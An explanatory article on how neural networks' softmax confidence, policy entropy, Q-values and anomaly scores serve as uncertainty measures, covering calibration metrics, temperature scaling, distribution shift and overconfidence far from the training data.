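# Softmax confidence, policy entropy, Q-values and anomaly scores as measures of how sure a model is

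## What are these signals, and when would one count as reliable?

Besides its final decision, a neural network that labels images, continues a text or steers a robot produces numbers that an engineer can read out, such as a probability for every possible answer, the spread of those probabilities, an estimate of future reward, and a measure of how far the input lies from the training data. People often treat these numbers as measures of how sure the model is and base rules on them. A hospital may send a scan to a radiologist whenever a classifier's top probability falls below 0.9. An operator may let a warehouse robot work alone until some score crosses a threshold. Researchers call the wider field uncertainty quantification. Some of its methods come from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950.

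Such rules work only if the number tracks something that matters to the person relying on it. Whether it does depends first on how the model computes the number.

### Four numbers

A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list. Its last layer gives each label a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

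pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An image classifier might assign logits of 2, 1 and 0 to the labels cat, fox and dog. The exponentials of these logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. Language models run the same calculation over many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) each time they add one to a text.

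It is tempting to read 0.67 as "right two times in three", but nothing in the formula makes it a true chance of being right. Softmax takes any three numbers and returns three positive ones that sum to one. Add 100 to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. Double the logits to 4, 2 and 0 and the top probability rises to 0.87, although the answer and the order of the labels have not changed. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, makes use of this freedom by dividing all the logits by one fitted number.)

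Training gives some reason to hope that softmax probabilities are reliable. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that this loss is lowest on average exactly when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. But the result assumes an ideal model and the whole population of cases. A finite network trained on a finite dataset may learn different probabilities, and the result doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) had already complained in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that softmax outputs are "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence".

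Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is about 0.83 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely, which for three options gives ln 3, or about 1.10. The same formula applies to an agent, a model that acts step by step in an environment. The agent's policy gives each available action a probability, and the entropy of those probabilities is the policy entropy. The maximum rises with the number of actions. For two actions it is about 0.69, so a value of 0.6 means near-total indecision for an agent with two actions but much less indecision for one with fifty.

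A Q-value belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. It is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that might happen, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q is measured in units of reward. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0 and γ is 1, the true Q-value equals the probability of success. With γ at 0.99, an action that is certain to succeed fifty steps later has a Q-value of only 0.61. Because Q is an average, a sure reward of 5 and a coin flip between 0 and 10 have the same Q-value. The agent only has a learned estimate of Q, which can be wrong. For example, some training methods repeatedly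 take the maximum over noisy estimates, which pushes the values up.

An anomaly score measures how unlike the training data an input is. In a typical version the engineer takes the network's internal activations for the input, its features φ(x), and computes the distance to the nearest training example x′:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Anomaly scores have many variants. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, list distances to the centre of each class, scaled by the spread of that class, and scores that use only the logits. All of them are usually compared with softmax confidence, itself used as an anomaly score. A distance of 14.2 has no meaning on its own. In the procedure described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), engineers score a set of familiar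 validation inputs, use the results to fix a cut-off, and then flag any new input beyond it. Most practical uses of all four signals follow a threshold rule like this one.

### The chance of being right, unfamiliarity, and success at the task

Asking whether a model is "sure" can mean asking how likely this particular answer is to be right, whether the input is unfamiliar, or whether the task as a whole will succeed. The answers to these questions can easily differ. A smudged digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is a familiar kind of input, but a classifier has a poor chance of labeling it correctly. A cat photographed in snow may be new to a classifier trained on indoor pictures and still get the correct label. A robot may execute every movement of a grasp as in its training data and still fail because the cup is glued to the table.

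Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give an example in which action probabilities don't reflect success. An agent makes two choices. At the first step, one action earns a reward of 1, and the agent always takes it. At the second step, neither action earns anything, and the agent picks between them at random. Its policy entropy at the second step is as high as two actions allow, yet the task has already succeeded. They make the same point about real robots. When an arm moves with nothing in its grip, opening or closing the gripper makes no difference, and a policy that copies demonstrators who fiddled with the gripper will show high uncertainty about it.

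Softmax confidence is meant to estimate the chance that an answer is right. Anomaly scores are meant to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and Q-values to predict success, provided the reward marks success. Policy entropy is not designed for any of these purposes and describes only how widely the policy spreads its choices. Anomaly scores also track unfamiliarity only loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that feature distances detect inputs with unusual features, which are not necessarily inputs from outside the training distribution. For example, a network trained only to separate cats from dogs need not keep the details that would distinguish a fox from either.

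A signal built for one purpose may still serve another tolerably well. Unfamiliar inputs often get lower softmax confidence, which makes it a usable baseline for anomaly detection. This pattern does not follow from the softmax formula, so one has to check it on data.

### Calibration and discrimination

The two most important standards for judging whether these signals are reliable are calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right cases above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values.

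A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a classifier is right 74 times in 100, and a program attaches the confidence 0.74 to every answer. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they cannot help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones because they are all the same. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that ranks its answers perfectly, although its highest confidence across 10,000 cases is 0.001. Its scores would be useful for sorting answers, but read as probabilities, they would suggest that the model is almost always wrong.

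The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues compute it by grouping predictions into bins of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 26 are right. Accuracy is 0.80 in the first group, 0.10 below its confidence, and 0.65 in the second, 0.05 above its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

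That figure depends on the bins. If all 100 predictions go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.04. It drops because the model's underconfidence in one group cancels part of its overconfidence in the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists this sensitivity and statistically biased estimates among the weaknesses of ECE, and notes that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

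The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. It splits exactly into two parts, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues write out. With predictions grouped by their stated value, fₖ for that value in group k and ȳₖ for the share of right answers there:

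Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ȳₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/N) ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)

The sum on the left is a squared version of the calibration error. The sum on the right reflects discrimination, because it is small when the score sorts cases into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For the 100 predictions above, the two sums are 0.007 and 0.187, which add up to a Brier score of 0.194.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong prediction are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The same definition applies when the positive cases are something else, such as unfamiliar inputs or failed tasks.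 In the example, 74 right and 26 wrong predictions make 1,924 pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 672 pairs and 940 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.59.

Here are the same 100 answers with four different sets of confidences attached:

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for the other 40 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
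| The same two groups, corrected to 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 for every right answer, 0 for every wrong one | 0.74 | 0.739 | 1.00 |

The useless constant beats the original model on ECE and, narrowly, on the Brier score, so a good score on one measure is little evidence that a signal is reliable. Measures can also disagree outside toy examples. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared ways of getting confidence scores from language models that reason at length before answering, and found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at picking out correct answers.

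Whether a signal must be calibrated or only rank cases well depends on how it will be used. A clinic with time to recheck twenty scans a day needs only a ranking good enough to pick out the twenty most doubtful ones. If the clinic instead wants to recheck every scan with more than a 5% chance of error, it needs accurate error probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* calls ranking less useful for deployment than calibration, which seems too sweeping given the first case.

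Both properties also depend on which cases the model is given. Suppose that of all the images a classifier labels with confidence 0.8, two thirds are sharp and get the right label 95% of the time, while one third are blurred and get it half the time. Overall 80% are right, so the classifier is calibrated at 0.8, though 0.8 is much too low for the sharp images and much too high for the blurred ones. If the classifier is then used with a worse camera, so that most images are blurred, accuracy at that confidence falls even though the network hasn't changed. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. A signal can be called reliable only for a given purpose and population, and it needs to be checked again after a shift.

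### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A low softmax confidence can have two different causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself. For example, no amount of study would settle which digit a smudged one is. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A picture of a bird may be perfectly clear, but its species was missing from the training photographs. The textbook remedy for epistemic uncertainty is more data. The distinction matters to an engineer who can pay for a thousand new labels, because spending them on smudged digits would be a waste.

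A single set of softmax probabilities cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since both can produce the same spread. The standard approach is therefore to compare several predictions for the same input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks from different random starting weights and average their predictions. The networks should agree on inputs that the training data cover well. Elsewhere the data constrain them less, and they may disagree. Ensembles commonly use five networks, which takes five times the computation of one. Gal and Ghahramani's alternative takes less computation. It uses dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of the network at each training step. They leave dropout on after training and run the same input through the network many times. Each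 pass uses a slightly different network, and the variation between passes is the uncertainty estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg judge ensembles to be better than dropout on most benchmarks. Dropout passes stay close to a single solution and tend to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

To turn disagreement into a number, researchers usually split the entropy:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

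The average of the members' entropies stands for the aleatoric part, and the rest of the averaged prediction's entropy, known as mutual information, stands for the epistemic part. If two networks both output 0.5 and 0.5 for two possible labels, the averaged prediction and each network's own prediction have entropy 0.693, so the mutual information, which measures disagreement, is zero. If one network outputs 0.99 and 0.01 and the other the reverse, the averaged softmax is the same as before, but each network's entropy is only 0.056, which leaves 0.637 for disagreement.

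Gillis and Trappenberg relay the criticism that the measure comes out low when the members differ but each is hesitant. For example, two networks that favour opposite labels by 0.7 to 0.3 score just 0.082. The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also unsettled. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, either "always yes" or "always no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if measured by disagreement, but close to the minimum if measured by how many candidate explanations remain. The paper also reports experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which makes them for practical purposes the same measure.

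*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a sharper objection. Its central construction can be explained with two coins. Every training example records a toss of a fair coin, but the model must predict a toss of a second coin, which has the same face on both sides. Nobody has seen which face. A million more tosses of the fair coin would leave the prediction at fifty-fifty, while one look at the second coin would settle it. By the usual measure this uncertainty is entirely epistemic, yet more of the same training data never reduces it.

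Ensembles do poorly here. Young proves that when training drives every network to the best available prediction, they all output fifty-fifty, so their disagreement shrinks to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same. If the networks instead fit one fixed data set exactly and the data leave the new prediction open, their disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. An anomaly score would at least reflect the absence of the second coin's tosses from the training data, but it would be the same if that coin were fair.

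## Does a classifier's softmax confidence match how often it is right?

A classifier's softmax confidence does not reliably match its accuracy. It can be much higher or lower, depending on how engineers trained the network and which images it classifies. On data like the training data, a simple correction usually brings confidence and accuracy within a few percentage points of each other. On other data, the correction is often not enough and can make calibration worse.

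### Why training can push confidence too high

Part of the explanation is the training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Suppose a network gives the labels cat, fox and dog the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a training photograph of a cat. The answer is already right, and the loss is 0.41. If the network doubles all its logits, the answer stays the same but the loss drops to 0.14. Scaling them up further keeps lowering the loss, which never reaches zero. So even after a network labels every training image correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by making the logits larger.

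On new images some answers are wrong, and there inflated logits are costly. Take 100 new photographs that all get these logits, of which 67 show cats, 24 foxes and 9 dogs. The network answers "cat" every time, so its accuracy is 67% in each row:

| Logits | Confidence | Loss on the training cat | Average loss on the 100 new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
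| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.31 |

In 2017, Guo and colleagues observed a real network getting better at picking labels while its probabilities got worse. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, a deep image network with shortcut connections between its layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% even as the loss on those images rose.

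In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later compared a ResNet with LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049 for LeNet and 0.165 for the ResNet, whose average confidence was far above its accuracy. The size of the gap depends on the dataset, which the common summary "old networks were calibrated, modern ones are not" leaves out. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the ECE was 0.030 for LeNet and 0.046 for the ResNet.

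To look for causes, Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. ECE grew substantially as they made a ResNet deeper or wider, even though the larger networks could make fewer mistakes. It also grew when they added batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network to make training easier. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that had become less common, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. These results are consistent with the inflated-logits explanation, since bigger networks fit the training images more easily and weight decay limits the size of the weights that produce the logits. But Guo and colleagues explicitly said they could not claim causality.

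### Temperature scaling

If the logits are too large, the obvious remedy is to shrink them. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37, so the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The top probability has dropped from 0.67 to 0.51. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes the order of the labels, so cat still comes first and accuracy stays the same. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability instead.

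To choose T, an engineer sets aside labelled images that played no part in training, freezes the network and records its logits for them. The best temperature is the one with the lowest total loss on these images, which *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes out as minimising

L(T) = −Σᵢ ln softmax(zᵢ/T)[yᵢ]

where zᵢ holds the logits for image i and yᵢ is its correct label. Suppose training has inflated the logits for the 100 photographs above to 4, 2 and 0. The average loss is 0.98 at T = 1, 0.83 at T = 2 and 0.89 at T = 4. The fit therefore settles at about 2, which brings the confidence down from 0.87 to 0.67, the actual share of cats. On a computer this takes a fraction of a second.

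Temperature scaling descends from Platt scaling, a method for two-class problems. Platt scaling turns the single logit z into σ(az + b), where σ is the two-class form of softmax and the engineer fits the slope a and the offset b. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Vector scaling adds parameters by fitting a separate slope and offset for each class, and matrix scaling adds more by letting each corrected logit depend on all the original ones.

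The extra freedom did not pay off in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. Vector scaling found nearly the same slope for every class, which amounts to a single temperature. Matrix scaling needs about ten thousand parameters for 100 classes and overfitted the held-out images. It left the CIFAR-100 ResNet with an ECE of 0.255, worse than no correction at all. Plain temperature scaling did much better on the same network:

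| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| 20 News (news articles, 20 topics) | Deep averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 |

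Temperature scaling adjusts confidence with a single number, T, so it can only correct a general tendency to be overconfident or underconfident. It cannot fix a network that is overconfident about foxes and underconfident about dogs. It also does little to help separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, it leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged. With more classes, some predictions may swap places, but T is the same for every image and carries no information about which answers are wrong.

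A bigger limitation is that T is fitted to one set of labels and may not suit other data. Suppose a new camera produces photographs that also get the logits 4, 2 and 0, but only half of them show cats. With T = 2 the confidence is still 0.67, when it should be 0.5. The engineer can't discover this from the logits and needs labels for photographs from the new camera. Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out images and the test images came from the same distribution.

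### Newer networks and underconfidence

Four years later the trend seemed to have reversed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, and they remained better calibrated after temperature scaling. Both were recent designs that don't use convolutions, the sliding filters in a ResNet. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs but better calibrated on corrupted ones.

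Minderer and colleagues suspected architecture was responsible, because the amount of pretraining data made little difference. They pretrained BiT, a ResNet-based model, on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest version had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reported a result that seemed to contradict both earlier papers. It compared ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, image networks from the early 2020s that it calls the current generation, with three older designs, ResNet, ViT and Swin. On ImageNet the newer networks were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the less accurate ViT, at 81.8%, had an ECE of 0.038. The newer networks looked better calibrated under distribution shift. On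 ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers collected afresh by the original procedure, their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, while that of the older networks was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

This improvement doesn't necessarily show that confidence fell as much as accuracy, because ECE measures the size of the gap between them and ignores its direction. Suppose a network has confidence 0.77 and accuracy 0.86 on familiar images, a gap of 0.09. A shift lowers its accuracy to 0.76 and its confidence to 0.74. The gap shrinks to 0.02, even though accuracy fell by 0.10 and confidence by only 0.03, because the network was underconfident before the shift.

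Minderer and colleagues had already described this effect in an appendix. One of their model families, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on clean images, and its calibration seemed to improve as the images became more corrupted. After temperature scaling on clean images, its calibration worsened under corruption, like that of the other families. Hekler and colleagues found something similar in EVA. Temperature scaling on clean images removed its underconfidence but raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe of five levels of image corruption.

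Hekler and colleagues present their findings as contradicting the 2021 study, but the results conflict mostly for uncorrected outputs. Temperature scaling lowers the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT, so the more accurate network is again better calibrated. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the conflict either. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins and Hekler and colleagues used 15, but the latter found the same pattern with 25 and 50 bins.

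Training seems to matter at least as much as architecture. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained several of the same designs from random starting weights to sort photographs into 25 broad categories. Their ConvNeXt, a smaller version than Hekler's, was overconfident on familiar kinds of image, with an average confidence of 95.4% and an accuracy of 91.3%. Their ViT, the design that was well calibrated in 2021, had a confidence of 92.5% and an accuracy of 84.1%, a wider gap than the ResNets showed. Without large-scale pretraining, neither ConvNeXt's underconfidence nor ViT's good calibration appeared. Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining only for BiT, so their results don't rule out that ViT's calibration depends on it.

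Results on medical images are similar. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the networks on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retina images, the convolutional ones (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were the best calibrated on all four datasets. When the skin images were corrupted, ECE rose with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. They did not run experiments to separate the effects of pretraining, regularization and data augmentation, so it remains unclear which of these causes the underconfidence.

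### Calibration under real-world shift

Blurring or pixelating ImageNet photographs is an easy way to simulate a dataset shift, but a hospital's images are more likely to change because it buys a new scanner. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including mammograms from other scanners, retina images from other countries, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new locations.

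They first compared ways to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing lowers the correct label's target from 1 and raises the others from 0. With three labels and the strength they used, the correct label's target is 0.967 and each of the others is 0.017. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by about 4.1, and a larger gap raises it. Entropy regularization subtracts a small multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss, which favors spread-out probabilities. Networks trained with both methods had the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks with everyday photographs, their ECE was half that of networks trained with the ordinary loss.

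After temperature scaling or an alternative correction, no special training loss consistently beat the ordinary one. Minderer and colleagues had already found that, after scaling, networks trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption, and they advised against using label smoothing for calibration. So label smoothing is useful to someone who must use the raw probabilities, but there is little reason to expect it to help someone who can fit a temperature.

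Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the held-out set used for calibration, about one for every ten ordinary images, and gave each texture a target of equal probability for all labels. For single networks, this improved calibration under distribution shift on all eight datasets, even though textures have nothing to do with mammograms or tissue slides. With the textures added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a recent method designed for such shifts.

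Adding textures with equal-probability targets can only raise the fitted temperature, because those targets favour the highest possible T. A higher temperature makes every prediction less confident, whether or not the input is familiar. This helps on shifted data, where most networks are overconfident, but does harm where the original temperature was about right. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration under shift often improved while calibration on familiar data got worse. An engineer who expects a large shift may accept that trade-off, but the correction does not detect the shift when it happens.

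Two other methods worked more broadly. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad sets of images) were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Averaging the predictions of three networks also helped. Under shift, scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration than scaling the average, and adding textures often made the averaged predictions worse.

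Even a subtle shift in the data can make a network overconfident. Su and colleagues trained networks to recognize broad categories from some subtypes and tested them on others, so the correct answer was still among the categories they had learned. This is like training a network to recognize "animal" from birds and cats, then testing it on deer. On the 25 ImageNet categories, a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy fell from 91.0% on subtypes it had seen to 60.7% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217. Across 22 combinations of dataset and network, accuracy dropped by 7 to 40 percentage points and confidence by 2 to 16.

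To test whether any loss of accuracy would have this effect, Su and colleagues corrupted pictures of familiar subtypes until the same ResNet's accuracy fell as much as it had on new subtypes. Its confidence fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 on the new ones. A network's confidence falls more on a blurry picture than on a sharp picture of something new. Corrupted ImageNet, the standard test of calibration under shift, therefore makes networks look rather better calibrated than they are on new subtypes.

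Temperature scaling on familiar subtypes narrowed the gap but did not close it. Confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC for separating the two fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most of the datasets, and by 0.05 on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs on which accuracy also fell least. Temperature scaling hardly changes the ranking, so it cannot correct this drop. These networks were trained from random weights, and pretraining reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

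Hospitals often use models trained elsewhere. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, using chest X-rays from one large American collection, CheXpert, and tested them on another, MIMIC-CXR. Both networks were underconfident on the CheXpert validation images, so the fitted temperatures, between 0.75 and 0.82, raised their confidence. On the MIMIC-CXR images, these temperatures barely changed the ECE but raised the average confidence of wrong predictions in all four combinations of network and condition, in one case from 0.72 to 0.76.

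The higher confidence on errors, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the main safety concern, is weaker evidence than it seems. Any temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, so confidence on errors was certain to rise in all four cases. Confidence on errors also doesn't measure calibration, since a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 also averages 0.9 on its errors. A more telling result is that the ECE of one network's fluid predictions at the second site was 0.181 both before and after the correction. The temperatures were also uncertain, because they were fitted on only 202 validation images.

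The methods that do best on familiar data do not always do best under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that rankings roughly held when they compared families of models on ImageNet and its variants, but rankings have been less stable on more specialised images. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranks seven calibration methods for medical models that combine images and text. For most of the models tested on retina images, the ranking on familiar data was unrelated or negatively related to the ranking on data from elsewhere. In satellite imagery, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that networks which are almost indistinguishable on clean data differ more in both accuracy and calibration under shift, and that their order changes. Choosing a model or a correction for a new site therefore requires at least some labelled cases from that site.

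### What the expected calibration error hides

Nearly all these comparisons rely on ECE. Cancelling within bins can make it too low, and small samples make it too high. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has 25 predictions in a bin, all at confidence 0.8, then on average 20 are right. But chance often makes it 18 or 23, and the expected gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.06, which is included in ECE as miscalibration. With 2,500 predictions in the bin, the gap shrinks to about 0.006. *V-ECE* (2026) notes more generally that noise keeps the binned estimate above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for the version with squared gaps, that the bias becomes negligible only when the number of bins is small relative to the number of cases.

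The bias is a bigger problem because it varies with a model's accuracy. Chance variation is largest when a bin's accuracy is near 50% and much smaller near 100%, so the bias raises ECE more for a less accurate model. Minderer and colleagues found that whether their more accurate BiT models looked better or worse calibrated after temperature scaling depended on the number of bins used to compute ECE. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) warns that the same bias can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong correction method.

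Researchers have proposed fixes, such as putting equal numbers of predictions in each bin or using smoothing instead of bins. A simpler safeguard is to check the conclusion against a score that doesn't use bins. Hekler and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Minderer and colleagues all did this with the Brier score, and their main findings held up. Large effects, such as the jump from 0.025 to 0.217 on new subtypes, are too big to be artefacts of binning, but differences of 0.01 between two models are much less reliable.

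Small differences in calibration may not matter much in practice. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models in a setting where the user can decline to act on doubtful predictions for a fixed penalty. One model had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the other had an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.009 lower. Using the more accurate model led to a lower overall penalty at abstention rates up to 70%.

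ECE is an average over whatever cases the test set contains, so it can hide a group on which the model is overconfident, however the bins are chosen. If the ResNet of Su and colleagues were tested on nine cases from familiar subtypes for every case from a new one, its overall accuracy would be about 88% and its average confidence about 92%, for an ECE of roughly 0.04. On the new subtypes, the network would be wrong 39% of the time at an average confidence of 82%, yet many engineers would accept the overall ECE. To detect this overconfidence, someone has to know that the group exists, label enough examples from it and compute its calibration error separately.

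## Do softmax confidence and anomaly scores notice unfamiliar inputs?

Softmax confidence usually falls on unfamiliar inputs, by enough to distinguish many of them from familiar ones, but it can stay near 1 on inputs that look nothing like the training data. Anomaly scores, which are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, work better on some kinds of unfamiliar input and worse on others. They have seldom beaten softmax confidence at the related task of catching wrong answers.

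### High confidence far from the training data

Scaling up the logits raises softmax confidence without any new evidence about the picture. In a very simple network, where each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, brightening the picture is enough to cause this. Multiplying every pixel by 5 turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 10, 5 and 0, which raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.993.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in a much larger family of networks. The family consists of networks built with ReLU, a common operation that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within one region, every logit is a linear function of the input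 x:

zₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Now multiply x by a growing number α, so that the input moves away from the origin in a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From then on the logits are

zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

The label with the largest vₖ · x has a higher score than every other label, by a margin that grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on these margins, so the top probability approaches 1 as α grows. The proof requires that no two labels have identical weights vₖ in that last region, and it excludes the rare directions in which two labels tie. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With T = 2, α has to be about twice as large to produce the same top probability.

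The theorem assumes inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues made images of random noise and found the smallest factor by which they had to multiply the pixel values for the network's confidence to reach 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers (SVHN). When they then cut the pixel values back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

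Medical and financial records often have no such natural maximum. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove a related result for a single feature that grows without bound. They assume that, beyond some point, each label's probability only rises or only falls as a feature grows, and that the network learns this trend. Under these assumptions, entropy and an ensemble's variance and mutual information all indicate near-certainty far from the data. In their plots on synthetic data, ensembles shrank the confident areas far from the training examples but did not remove them.

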